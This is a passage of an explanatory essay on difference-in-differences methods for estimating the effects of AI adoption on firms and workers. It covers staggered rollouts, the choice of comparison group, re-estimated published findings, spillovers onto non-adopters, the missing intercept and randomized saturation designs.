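When nearly everyone adopts a technology, researchers run out of units to compare adopters with, which severely limits what they can learn. A company that gives all its programmers an assistant over six months can estimate at most about six months of effects, however long it keeps records afterwards. It cannot estimate the effects on the last people to receive the assistant, and their gains are the hardest to guess if the company started with its keenest teams. The comparison group also shrinks as the rollout proceeds, so estimates for the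 longest use depend on the fewest and perhaps the least typical units.

Better models make the limit more serious. If a model comes out after the last firm has adopted AI, researchers cannot use the rollout to estimate the model's effect compared with having no AI. They could still compare firms that received the new model early with firms that kept the old one longer, but that comparison measures the effect of an upgrade. Adding up the effects of successive upgrades requires a staggered rollout for each one.

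American businesses as a whole may still be some way from running out of non-users to compare with adopters. Only a quarter report using AI in the latest Census Bureau figures, although surveys of executives find much higher use, so there may be fewer real non-users than the Census figures imply. Non-users run out sooner within occupations or companies where almost everyone uses AI.

Researchers can estimate effects after the last adoption date only by adding assumptions. The event-study regression above recovered the 30 because it assumed that both cohorts gained the same amount in their first period. Researchers could instead assume that the effect on early adopters has stopped changing, which would make them valid comparison units for later adopters. Baker, Larcker and Wang accept this assumption when there is good reason to believe it. It is hard to defend for AI because early adopters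 also receive each new model.

### Never-adopters or not-yet-adopters

While some units remain without AI, researchers can often choose between never-adopters and not-yet-adopters as the comparison group. Baker and colleagues emphasize in their guide that this is a choice between two versions of the parallel trends assumption. Using never-adopters requires each cohort to share its underlying trend with them, and using not-yet-adopters requires it to also share that trend with every cohort that has yet to adopt.

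Never-adopters form a fixed comparison group that lasts until the end of the data, but they may be very different from adopters. In the Medicaid example, seven of the ten states that never expanded the program are in the South, compared with four of the 22 that expanded it in 2014. Similarly, firms that never adopt AI may be concentrated in work with few office tasks. If law firms adopt AI and roofing companies do not, a slump in construction will make the effect of AI on law firms look better than it is.

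Not-yet-adopters usually resemble adopters more than never-adopters do, since they choose the same technology a little later. Including them also enlarges the comparison group, which can make the estimate more precise. But they may change their behavior before they adopt. Suppose the late firms spend part of period 2 training staff for their own AI tool, and their output falls from 100 to 97. The early firms' estimated gain becomes 10 − (−3) = 13 instead of 10. Not-yet-adopters may also work in the same teams as the adopters or compete for the same clients, which makes spillovers more likely.

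One remedy for anticipation is to exclude soon-to-adopt firms from the comparison group. If firms start reacting three months before they adopt, each month's comparison group should include only firms more than three months from adoption. This shortens the usable period further. In the three-period example, a reaction one period ahead would make it impossible to estimate any effect, because the early firms would have no baseline free of anticipation and the late firms would already be reacting in period 2.

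The group of firms that have not yet adopted also changes over time. If the remaining firms become less and less like the adopters, the estimated effect may rise or fall for that reason alone. The guide describes a minimum wage study that avoided this by using only places whose own increase came after the period being estimated, so the comparison group stayed the same throughout.

Which units count as never-adopters depends on when the data end. The guide's Medicaid data stop in 2019, so seven states that expanded the program between 2020 and 2023 count as never-adopters. A study of AI that ends in December 2025 would likewise count a firm that adopts in January 2026 as a never-adopter, though it may have spent the autumn preparing. Restricting the comparison group to never-adopters therefore does not rule out anticipation while AI is still spreading.

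A software default can determine the comparison group without the researcher noticing. *Comparison groups*, a guide to the Stata command csdid, says the command now defaults to all not-yet-adopters, including never-adopters. An older version and the corresponding R package default to never-adopters only. If a researcher asks for never-adopters and there are none, the current command gives a warning and uses the last cohort to adopt instead. The guide recommends using all not-yet-adopters unless there are many never-adopters and the researcher can defend them as comparable. It also warns that similar results from both groups do not prove that either group is valid, since both results may share the same error.

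For AI, the better comparison group depends on how firms or workers got their adoption dates. Not-yet-adopters are the natural choice if the timing was close to random. If firms chose their own dates and announced their plans long in advance, never-adopters from the same industry may be safer.

### What re-estimation did to published results

To test the traditional regression, Baker, Larcker and Wang simulated company profits with three adoption dates. Every company eventually adopted, and the effects changed over time at rates that varied randomly around zero. The true average effect was zero, but the regression found a statistically significant effect in 79% of the simulations, compared with about 5% for a sound test.

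They then re-estimated two published finance results. One paper had found that removing restrictions on bank branches reduced income inequality in American states. The other had found that reforms of company boards in 41 countries raised firms' Tobin's Q, the ratio of their market value to their assets. The table gives the estimates without control variables, with standard errors in parentheses.

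| Reform and outcome | Traditional regression | Callaway and Sant'Anna | Stacked regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank branching, log of inequality index | −0.022 (0.008) | 0.001 (0.007) | 0.000 (0.005) |
| Major board reforms, Tobin's Q | 0.110 (0.05) | 0.062 (0.135) | 0.063 (0.051) |
| First board reforms, Tobin's Q | 0.136 (0.07) | 0.116 (0.094) | 0.166 (0.055) |

The banking result disappears in the new estimates. Goodman-Bacon's decomposition shows why: comparisons with already-treated states had 86% of the weight in the original estimate, and the valid comparisons averaged close to zero. Every state had removed its restrictions by 1999, but the data ran to 2007, so the last years contained no valid comparisons. The new estimates cover at most ten years after each reform, which may account for part of the change.

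The evidence against the board-reform finding is weaker. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gives a smaller effect of major reforms, but its standard error of 0.135 makes it compatible with both zero and the original estimate of 0.110. The stacked estimate for first reforms is larger than the original, although firms' values had been rising before those reforms. The original researchers replied with a new analysis that added Ivory Coast, Venezuela and Vietnam, which had no reforms, but it is doubtful that these countries' stock markets would have followed the same path as those of the reforming countries.

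Two papers chosen for re-examination cannot show how common the problem is. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to replicate 1,430 staggered estimates from 116 papers in general economics journals. Switching from the traditional regression to Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach reversed the estimate's sign in 14.9% of comparisons, and switching to imputation did so in 12.0%. Only about 4% and 3% of comparisons, respectively, had both a sign reversal and a statistically significant difference between the two estimates. The newer methods were also less precise. Standard errors were on average 40% larger with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach and 9% larger with imputation.

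The traditional regression did relatively well because negative weights were usually small. Ignoring signs, they made up 1.4% of the total weight in the median study, compared with 25% in the three-period example. But on average about 40% of the units in Hull's sample were never-adopters. With imputation, the sign reversed less often in studies with more never-adopters. With Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach, it reversed more often in studies where more units had adopted before the data began. Many studies of AI will have few never-adopters and effects that grow, so they are likely to be riskier than Hull's typical study.

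Results from business research are less reassuring. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated Hull's exercise with 355 estimates from 40 papers. The sign reversed in 25.1% of comparisons with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach and in 18.0% with imputation. Most of the disagreement came from data in which units enter and leave, where the old and new estimates had correlations of 0.47 and 0.55, compared with 0.92 and 0.99 in the other data. Fewer than 30 papers contributed to each set of comparisons, so one paper can change these figures noticeably.

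Entry and exit matter in studies of AI too, because programmers change jobs and start-ups close. If weaker programmers leave a team after it adopts AI, average output rises even if nobody works faster. In one dataset that Proserpio examined, comparing the averages of all units present in each period gave an estimate with the opposite sign from the one obtained by following only units observed in both periods. Researchers using a newer estimator therefore still need to report how they handled people and firms that left.

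The guide by Baker and colleagues recommends starting with the research question instead of a familiar regression. The researcher first decides which cohort-time effects to estimate and how to weight them, then states which form of parallel trends each comparison requires. The researcher then estimates each two-group comparison separately before combining them. This makes it easier to see whether two studies disagree about the effect of AI or just averaged over different adopters and periods.

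All these estimators assume no interference. In the earlier example where the early firms took clients from the late ones, every one of them would still give 15 instead of 10, because each uses the late firms as comparison units until they adopt AI.

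## What the estimate means when adopters affect everyone else

The late firms in that example lost clients because the early firms had AI. AI adoption also has other effects on firms that have not adopted it, and some of these effects help them.

### How one firm's AI affects another

Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts faster. It may take clients from nearby firms that do not use AI, and it may hire some of their lawyers to handle the extra work. If it needs fewer people instead, the other firms can recruit the lawyers it lets go. It may also cut its fees. This hurts rivals without AI, which then have to charge less too, but saves money for companies without AI that buy legal advice.

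Know-how mostly helps firms that adopt later. A late adopter can hire someone from an early adopter who knows which tasks the tool handles badly. Vendors can also use early customers' data to improve the product. A better product doesn't help firms until they adopt it, so it increases the gains of late cohorts without changing the comparison group's output. Adoption can also spread because firms imitate competitors that have bought AI.

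Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied how AI know-how moves with workers. They searched about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI skills, found about 1.2 million AI workers, and traced their moves between employers. For each of 3,502 American public companies, they calculated the average share of AI workers at the firms from which it had hired AI workers in the previous five years. They related this average to the company's sales, holding constant its materials, capital and labor, including its own AI staff.

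Doubling the average share was associated with about 0.35% higher sales, which is small, but AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce. Wang and colleagues estimate that, relative to the number of workers involved, the spillover was two to three times that of traditional information technology. The benefit seemed to come only from hiring from firms with flat hierarchies or a habit of rapid experimentation. However, they measure flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels, which is at most 12. A firm with 50,000 employees therefore always counts as flatter than one with 500, so the flatness result may partly reflect the size of the source firms.

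The hiring also may not have caused the higher sales. The study compares companies within an industry without removing permanent differences between them, so the same pattern could appear if well-run companies both sell more and attract staff from AI-intensive employers. The researchers try to address this by using differences between states in how strictly courts enforce noncompete agreements, but companies choose which states they hire from. Most of the data also come from before ChatGPT, so the study is mainly about specialists who build AI systems. If its conclusion is right, a comparison firm can gain from AI by hiring an early adopter's staff, even though no record shows the firm as an adopter.

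The evidence for imitation is stronger because it comes from an experiment. In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) added questions to a European Central Bank survey in late 2025 and analyzed answers from 3,316 firms in 12 countries. They first asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. On average, firms guessed 14 percentage points too low for their own country and 7 points too low for the three large economies. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true shares.

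The firms that received this information planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. Because firms had misjudged domestic and foreign peers differently, the researchers could estimate the response to each group separately. When a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI, it raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.57 percentage points. Beliefs about foreign peers had no statistically significant effect. UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?* describes an earlier experiment with the Bank of Italy in which factories likewise responded to news that domestic competitors were ahead of them in using robots.

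Firms may copy their peers because they fear falling behind or because they take the peers' investment as a sign that AI is worth buying. Baumann and colleagues find a larger response in less concentrated domestic markets, which suggests that competition is part of the reason. However, the experiment measures plans, which firms may not carry out.

When firms imitate each other, one firm's adoption date depends on another's. If early adoption pushes the most threatened rivals to buy AI within a year, those rivals leave the comparison group, and the firms that face the least competition remain. Firms respond weakly to adoption by foreign peers, which is a reason to look for comparison firms abroad. But foreign firms have different wages, laws and business cycles, which makes parallel trends harder to defend.

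### What the estimate measures

*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2026) works out what DiD measures when any unit's adoption may affect any other unit's outcome. A firm's output can then depend on the whole pattern of adoption. With 20 firms, there are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million, and a firm's output could be different under each. The derivation needs only two of these patterns, the actual rollout and the one in which no firm adopts.

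Write Yᵢₜ(R) for the output of firm i in period t under the real rollout, and Yᵢₜ(0) for its output if no firm adopts. In period 2, when only the early firms have AI, define

T = E[Yᵢ₂(R) − Yᵢ₂(0) | early firms]

S = E[Yᵢ₂(R) − Yᵢ₂(0) | late firms].

T is the total effect on adopters. It includes AI's effect within each early firm and the effects early firms have on one another, for instance by competing for the same clients. S is the spillover on the comparison group.

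Parallel trends now means that both groups would have changed by the same amount, c, if no firm had adopted AI. Nobody has AI in period 1 and nobody anticipates it, so output in that period is the same in both worlds. The early firms' output therefore changes by c + T and the late firms' by c + S. Subtracting gives

DiD = (c + T) − (c + S) = T − S.

The estimate equals the total effect on adopters minus the spillover on the comparison group. In the two-period example, T is 10, and the estimate depends on what happens to the late firms. The last row of the table shows a different case, in which AI sets off a price war and both groups lose revenue.

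| Total effect on early firms | Spillover on late firms | DiD estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| −5 | −15 | 10 |

An estimate of 0 may mean that AI had no effect or that it helped early and late firms equally. An estimate of 10 may come from a useful tool with no spillovers or from a price war in which the early firms lost less than the late ones. A researcher who has only the estimate cannot tell these cases apart.

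Mealli and Viviens use David Card and Alan Krueger's minimum wage study to illustrate the problem. New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. Average full-time-equivalent employment per fast-food restaurant rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in eastern Pennsylvania. The DiD estimate is therefore 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant. Most of this estimate comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, and part of that fall could be a spillover if workers there crossed the border for better pay.

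### What assumptions can save

Rearranging the formula gives T = DiD + S, so a researcher who knows only the sign of the spillover can still bound the effect on adopters. If the spillover is positive or zero, the estimate is a lower bound, so an estimate of 5 means that adopters gained 5 or more. If the spillover is negative or zero, the estimate is an upper bound.

An upper bound is less useful to someone who wants to show that AI works. If the negative spillover is unknown, an estimate of 15 is compatible with a gain of 10, no gain, or a loss. The researcher can narrow this range by putting a bound on the spillover. If the late firms lost at most 5, the early firms gained at least 10. The early firms gained nothing only if the late firms lost 15, and a reader can judge whether that is plausible.

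The sign is easiest to defend when one channel dominates. Programmers who share tips with teammates still waiting for a coding assistant probably help them. Freelancers who use AI to win a fixed number of contracts probably hurt the freelancers who bid against them. But Mealli and Viviens warn that the sign is often unclear when effects spread through a whole market. A law firm that adopts AI late might lose clients worth 5 points of output and gain 3 points from lawyers who learned to use AI elsewhere, but a researcher who knows only that both channels exist can't tell which is larger.

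A researcher who cannot defend a sign for the spillover may still be able to argue that adoption affects adopters more than anyone else. If so, the estimate has the right sign, although its size may be wrong. The sign can be wrong only if the spillover goes in the same direction as the effect on adopters and is larger, as in the price war. One study of California's ban on affirmative action in university admissions used this kind of argument when it compared underrepresented minority students with the other students, who may have gained places because of the ban. There were about four times as many other students, so the ban probably affected each of them less. The same argument may work early in an AI rollout, when many firms without AI share the losses, but it weakens as fewer of them remain.

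A researcher can also drop the comparison between groups and assume how much each group would have changed without the treatment. If employment in both states would have stayed constant, the minimum wage increase added 0.59 workers per restaurant in New Jersey and removed 2.16 in Pennsylvania. If employment could have drifted by even one worker per restaurant in either direction, the effect in New Jersey lies between −0.41 and 1.59, so it could be negative or positive. For AI, it is hard to limit how large the drift could have been because interest rates and demand also changed while the tools were spreading.

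### Why a different estimator does not help

To measure the total effect, a researcher needs to know what firms would have produced if nobody had adopted. Once adoption affects everyone, no firm's output shows this, so neither a newer estimator nor random adoption dates can supply it.

Even a comparison group that AI does not affect may not be enough to measure AI's total effect. Suppose the late firms lose clients to rivals that adopted early and fall from 100 to 95 in period 2, then adopt AI in period 3 and reach 105. A third group of firms serves other customers, never adopts and stays at 100. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses period 2 as the baseline and gives (105 − 95) − (100 − 100) = 10. This is the late firms' own-adoption effect, or what they gained by adopting after their rivals had. But they would have been at 100 if nobody had adopted, so the total effect of AI on them is 5.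 The imputation method uses the average of the two earlier periods, 97.5, as the baseline and gives 7.5.

Spillovers can also distort an event-study graph. If the early firms' gain stays at 10 while the late firms fall from 100 to 95 and then to 90, the estimate rises from 15 to 20. A researcher might conclude that the early firms were learning to use AI better, although only their rivals' losses had grown.

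Unaffected comparison firms are also hard to find, because the firms most like an adopter are usually the most exposed to its adoption. Some researchers keep nearby firms in the data and use an exposure mapping, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for measuring how exposed each firm is to other firms' adoption. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* uses this approach.

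### Why effects on firms do not add up

Suppose a market has 100 firms with 100 workers each. Twenty firms adopt AI and gain 10 workers each, or 200 in total. The other 80 lose 2.5 each, also 200 in total, so total employment does not change. The DiD estimate is 10 − (−2.5) = 12.5 workers per adopter, and multiplying it by the 20 adopters would wrongly imply a net gain of 250 jobs.

Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse: the DiD estimate, the effect on adopters, and the effect of adoption by the whole market. In this example they are 12.5, 10 and, if firms can grow only by taking work from one another, 0. The effect on adopters is a weighted average of the other two, and here the weights are the shares of firms with and without AI:

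0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 10.

The same problem arises in a small trial. If only one firm adopts and the estimate is still 12.5, that firm gains about 12.4 workers and each of its 99 rivals loses about 0.125. Each rival's loss is too small to notice, and the estimate is almost exactly right for the adopter. Yet total employment is unchanged, and universal adoption would still create no jobs. A negligible spillover on each comparison firm therefore does not make it safe to apply the estimate to wider adoption.

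When prices fall, the effect of universal adoption can have the opposite sign from the estimate. Suppose 100 translation agencies each translate 1,000 pages a month at $10 a page. AI raises an adopter's output by 10%, and each 1% increase in the market's total output lowers the price by 2%. If 20 agencies adopt, total output rises by 2% and the price falls to $9.60. Each adopter then earns $10,560 a month (1,100 pages at $9.60), a gain of $560, while each of the others earns $9,600, a loss of $400. The DiD estimate is the difference between these changes, a gain of $960 per adopter. If every agency adopts, the price falls to $8 and each earns $8,800, a loss of $1,200.

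Customers receive 10% more pages for 12% less money, so that loss isn't a loss to society. But an agency owner who used the estimate to forecast revenue under universal adoption would be badly wrong. Minton and Mulligan show that in a market of this kind, the estimate and the effect of universal adoption have opposite signs exactly when demand is inelastic, meaning customers buy only a little more when the price falls.

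### Robots in French manufacturing

Industrial robots provided evidence of this problem before generative AI spread. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms. Only 598 of them, about 1%, bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but these firms had 20% of manufacturing employment. Their total hours of work rose by 10.9% relative to other firms, after adjustment for initial size, productivity, industry and location. Weighting firms by employment reduces this to 5.4%. Taken alone, these results might suggest that robots create jobs.

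The researchers then measured how much each firm competed with robot buyers, based on the industries it sold in. They compared firms with the same main industry but a different mix of sales. When adoption among a firm's competitors was 10 percentage points higher, its employment fell by 2.5%, with a standard error of 1.1. Accounting for this competition also reduced the adopters' own estimated employment gain from 5.4% to 3.5%, with a standard error of 2.2, so it was no longer clearly different from zero.

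Acemoglu and colleagues combine these estimates to calculate the effect on employment across the whole industry. Adopters' own growth added 0.7% and their competitors' losses removed 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%. The size of this fall is uncertain, since it shrinks to 1.2% with controls for broader industry groups and grows to 4.1% with a different way of adding up the losses.

Selection could also bias the estimates, because firms that are about to grow may buy robots to meet the demand they expect. That would exaggerate the gain from robots. It could also exaggerate the harm to competitors, who might have lost business to these firms anyway. And the calculation leaves out jobs created in other industries, for example because robots made goods cheaper. The study gives a good reason to check employment at competitors before treating hiring by AI adopters as job creation, though it doesn't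 estimate how many jobs AI will create or destroy.

### The missing intercept

*From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Benjamin Moll, expresses the problem of adding up as an equation. Adapted to AI, it is

Yᵢₜ = α + βDᵢₜ + γXₜ + εᵢₜ.

Dᵢₜ marks adoption as before, and Xₜ is the share of all firms that have AI in period t. The coefficient β measures the gap between firms with and without AI, and γ measures how adoption across the market affects every firm in it. Averaging over all firms gives

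average Y = α + (β + γ)Xₜ,

so the effect of AI on the whole market depends on β + γ.

In the market of 100 firms, β is 12.5 and γ is −12.5. When a fifth of firms have AI, every firm loses 0.2 × 12.5 = 2.5 workers, and the adopters also gain 12.5. The two coefficients add up to zero, but a regression that compares firms in the same period can estimate only β. Xₜ is the same for every firm, so the period's constant absorbs its effect. Economists call this problem the missing intercept. The comparison estimates the slope, which is the difference between firms with and without AI, but not the shift in level that all firms share.

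Albrecht (2025), in *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression*, distinguishes two things that a comparison between units can miss. One is a response that reaches everyone equally, such as a central bank cutting interest rates because unemployment has risen. The other is the movement of workers and customers between units. A researcher might trace this movement, but no comparison within the country can reveal the effect of a national interest rate.

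One remedy is to compare whole markets. In the example, a researcher could compare total employment in the market with total employment in a similar market without AI and correctly find no effect. If AI adoption in the first market doesn't affect the second, the comparison also shows that adopters gained 10 workers on average and their rivals lost 2.5. The researcher can then predict the effect of universal adoption by assuming that the loss grows in proportion to adoption. A loss of 2.5 workers per firm when 20% adopt becomes 12.5 when all do, which cancels the 12.5-worker gap between adopters and rivals.

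Comparing markets instead of firms gives a less precise estimate, because there are far fewer markets. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared 240 French industries, they found that 20 percentage points more robot adoption went with 2.6% less employment, but the standard error was 1.6. Markets may also adopt at different rates because they were already growing or shrinking. Separate markets are especially hard to find for AI, since the same chatbots are available in most places and much of the work they affect is sold online. The comparison still leaves out workers who move between markets and responses that reach every market.

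Economists can also supply the intercept with a model of how wages, prices and jobs adjust. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) presents one for AI. In it, workers choose occupations and gain skills on the job, and productivity in an occupation depends on how well workers' skills fit its tasks. Economists can use such a model to trace displaced workers into other occupations, which they cannot do by comparing adopting and non-adopting firms. But the answer depends on the researchers' assumptions about how the economy works.

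Research on Chinese imports shows how much the missing intercept can matter. A well-known study compared American regions that were more and less exposed to the imports, then scaled up the difference to estimate that about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs were lost. Albrecht describes two later attempts to supply the missing intercept. One model links regions through trade and production chains, so that a shrinking factory town makes nearby firms less productive, and estimates a loss of 2.2 million jobs. Another allows for changes in how many people want to work and estimates a gain of about 1.5 million. The regional comparisons cannot settle which is right, because the two models differ over the part of the effect that the comparisons leave out.

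Researchers can rely less on a full model by using evidence from the economy's past. In *The Missing Intercept*, Wolf gives conditions under which a change in private spending affects the rest of the economy in the same way as a change in government spending. When those conditions hold, researchers can estimate the missing part from the historical effects of government spending. For the American tax rebates of 2008, he concludes that the missing part was probably close to zero. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* presents a statistical method for estimating individual and aggregate effects together, and applies it to government spending and stock market wealth.

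Neither approach transfers easily to AI. Wolf's result is about spending, but AI also changes what workers and firms can produce. Economists also have no long record of similar episodes to estimate the aggregate effect from. Moll guesses that the missing intercept has no general solution and that each application will need its own.

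## Measuring the effect on firms and workers that have not adopted

A comparison between firms cannot reveal an effect of AI that reaches all of them equally, but many spillovers are uneven. A law firm loses more clients when its closest competitors adopt AI than when distant ones do, and a programmer picks up more tips about a coding assistant when half the team has one than when only a few people do. Researchers can use these differences to estimate spillovers instead of assuming there are none.

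### Measuring exposure

They first need an exposure mapping, the rule for measuring how exposed each firm is to others' adoption. One mapping for competition is the share of a firm's rivals that have adopted AI, weighted by how much each rival's market overlaps with the firm's own:

Hᵢₜ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼDⱼₜ.

Firm i's exposure to its rivals' AI in period t is the sum of wᵢⱼDⱼₜ over all its rivals j. Dⱼₜ is 1 if rival j has AI in period t and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢⱼ is rival j's share of the competition that firm i faces, so the weights add up to 1. A researcher might estimate the weights from how many customers ask both firms for quotes. If a law firm has three rivals with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third adopt AI, its exposure is 0.7.

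Researchers who use a mapping assume that nothing else about other firms' adoption matters. With this one, they assume that the law firm loses as much business when its largest rival adopts AI as when both smaller ones do, and that how long the rivals have had AI makes no difference. Other spillovers need other weights. For know-how, the weights could be the shares of a firm's new staff who came from each of the other firms. Inside a company, exposure could be the share of a programmer's teammates who have the assistant. Researchers often group units by level of exposure, such as none, low and high, so that each group has enough units to compare.

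### Three effects from four numbers

Suppose every firm's output index is 100 in period 1, when no firm has AI. Some firms adopt it in period 2, and a firm counts as exposed if any of its rivals has adopted it. The table gives average output in period 2.

| | Unexposed | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 102 | 97 |
| With AI | 114 | 107 |

Suppose also that all four groups would have reached 102 if no firm had adopted. For adopters with adopting rivals, the three effects are

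- own-adoption effect: 107 − 97 = 10
- spillover: 97 − 102 = −5
- total effect: 107 − 102 = 5.

The total effect is the sum of the other two. Adopting AI raises these firms' output by 10 points given what their rivals have done, but their output is only 5 points higher than if AI had never arrived. For unexposed adopters, the own-adoption effect is 114 − 102 = 12, so adopting AI raises a firm's output more when its rivals lack it.

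Ordinary DiD ignores exposure. If 80% of adopters and 40% of the other firms are exposed, adopters' output rises by 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 14 = 8.4 on average. The other firms' average change is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0, so the estimate is 8.4. This equals the average total effect of 6.4 minus the average spillover of −2 on the comparison firms, as in the formula from Mealli and Viviens. It is smaller than the average own-adoption effect of 10.4.

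Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Interference*, works out how far the ordinary estimate is from the own-adoption effect. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) summarizes the formula for exposure with two states:

gap = (share of adopters exposed − share of comparison firms exposed) × spillover.

Here the gap is (0.8 − 0.4) × (−5) = −2. If exposure were equally common in both groups, ordinary DiD would give the own-adoption effect.

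### Using units that spillovers do not reach

Some methods rely on units far enough from any adopter to be unaffected. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts 2021) develops this approach for policies that stop at a geographic boundary. Researchers sort comparison units near the boundary into rings by distance from the nearest treated place, for example 0 to 20 miles and 20 to 40 miles, and estimate a separate spillover effect for each ring. They have to assume how far the spillover reaches, but not how quickly it fades.

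For staggered rollouts, Butts uses a two-stage estimator. Like the imputation method, the first stage predicts outcomes without AI, but it uses only observations with neither adoption nor exposure. The second stage averages the difference between actual and predicted outcomes, separately for adopters and for each ring. In the example, the first stage predicts 102 for every firm in period 2. The second stage gives an average total effect of 6.4 on adopters and a spillover of −5 on exposed firms without AI.

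Measuring the effect on non-adopters requires some units that spillovers don't reach and that would have followed the same trend as the adopters if nobody had adopted. The comparison doesn't split the total effect on adopters into the effect of their own adoption and the effect of exposure to others' adoption, because nobody observes how exposure would have affected them if they had not adopted.

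*A Simple Approach to Staggered Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Spillovers* (Fiorini, Lee and Pfeifer, 2024) uses almost the same calculation to estimate the effect a unit would experience if it were the only adopter. Its regression has a coefficient for each cohort in each period after it adopts, and further coefficients for units that have not adopted but may be exposed to spillovers. With those extra coefficients, the trend is estimated only from units with neither AI nor exposure. The method works only if some never-adopters are unaffected by spillovers and if spillovers on a unit stop completely once it adopts.

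Their example of a water treatment plant shows when this assumption is plausible. A village benefits from a plant upstream until it builds its own, after which its water quality depends only on its own plant. Similarly, a programmer without a coding assistant may rely on a teammate who has one, then stop after getting one. The assumption is less plausible for law firms, because firms with AI still compete with each other. It implies that otherwise similar exposed and unexposed adopters have the same output, but in the table one group is at 107 and the other at 114. The regression would give an average effect of 6.4, which is below either group's own-adoption effect.

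Fiorini and colleagues apply their method to Ford's rollout of a device for recovering stolen cars, which it installed in certain models in certain Mexican states. The original study had found 52% more thefts of the same models in states without the device, which suggests that thieves moved. Correcting for such spillovers and for staggered adoption gave a larger estimated effect of the device than the original specification. But the correction makes the estimates less precise because it discards every exposed observation when estimating the trend. In their simulations, it could bring little benefit when spillovers were small and treatment effects were similar across units.

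### Comparing units with the same exposure

Xu instead compares adopters with non-adopters at the same level of exposure. This gives own-adoption effects of 107 − 97 = 10 for exposed firms and 114 − 102 = 12 for unexposed ones. Parallel trends has to hold only between firms with the same exposure, so industries under heavy competition from AI can follow a different path from the rest. Researchers can estimate the effect among exposed firms even if no unexposed firm exists, which is especially useful for studying AI. But they need both adopters and non-adopters at each level of exposure. *Dynamic Difference-in-Differences with Interference* (Xu 2026) extends the approach to several periods and staggered adoption.

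*Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*, by the economist Hayato Tagawa, obtains the own-adoption, total and spillover effects for each cohort from two comparisons. To find the own-adoption effect, Tagawa compares adopters with never-adopters that have the same exposure, as Xu does. To find the total effect, he compares adopters with never-adopters that have the exposure the adopters would have had in a chosen alternative scenario. If nobody adopts in that scenario, exposed adopters at 107 are compared with unexposed never-adopters at 102, so the total effect is 5. Subtracting the own-adoption effect of 10 from the total effect gives a spillover effect of −5.

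The measured effect depends on which alternative world the researcher chooses. If the researcher asks what would have happened had only one cohort gone without AI, a firm in that cohort whose rival adopted earlier would still be exposed to the rival's adoption. The total effect on the firm would then be 10 instead of 5, and the spillover would be zero. The data are the same, but this comparison takes the rival's adoption as given.

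The method requires some units that never adopt in each exposure state being compared, and parallel trends within each state. It also requires a baseline period in which no unit has adopted or been exposed. Unlike the method of Fiorini and colleagues, it allows adopters to remain exposed to one another.

Tagawa applies it to Community Health Centers, which opened in American counties at different times from 1965 onward. The sample contains 114 counties whose first center opened by 1974 and 2,423 that never had one. A county counts as exposed if another county within 75 miles has a center. The outcome is age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people aged 50 and older. The table gives estimates for the fourth year after opening.

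| Effect | Change in deaths per 100,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect on counties with centers | −232.8 | −324.7 to −140.9 |
| Own-adoption effect | −73.7 | −124.0 to −23.5 |
| Spillover on counties with centers | −159.1 | −246.9 to −71.3 |
| Spillover on counties without centers | −45.7 | −81.3 to −10.2 |
| Ordinary DiD | −74.9 | −99.8 to −50.1 |

The ordinary estimate is close to the own-adoption effect but only a third of the total effect. The estimates imply that centers elsewhere save more than twice as many lives in a county as its own center does, which is surprising. The total effect comes from comparing counties that have centers to never-adopters more than 75 miles from any center. If mortality would have fallen more slowly in those remote counties anyway, the method would exaggerate both the total effect and the spillover. Tests on data from before the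 rollout found no clear difference in trends, but they cannot rule out a later one.

This application had unusually good data. The records start in 1959, no county was exposed before 1965, and the opening dates are known for all counties in the exposure calculation. But exposure became common as the rollout continued, which left fewer unexposed counties for comparison in the later years.

### Randomizing how many people adopt

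A randomized saturation design deliberately varies exposure to the treatment. The researcher randomly assigns each group a share of people to treat, with the share differing across groups, then randomly chooses whom to treat within each group. *Interference and Spillover Effects*, a textbook chapter, describes this as the way economists measure displacement and market-wide spillovers in experiments.

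A company could randomly divide 60 programming teams into three sets of 20 and give an AI coding assistant to nobody in the first set, 30% of each team in the second, and 70% of each team in the third. The table shows possible results for output per programmer.

| Share of team with assistant | Without assistant | With assistant | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | n/a | 100 |
| 30% | 102 | 110 | 104.4 |
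| 70% | 104 | 111 | 108.9 |

Programmers without the assistant gain 2 points in the 30% teams and 4 points in the 70% teams, which measures the spillover. Within the 30% teams, the effect of a programmer's own adoption is 110 − 102 = 8 points. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives a team gain of 2.4 points, but the actual gain is 4.4 because the spillover raises everyone's output by 2.

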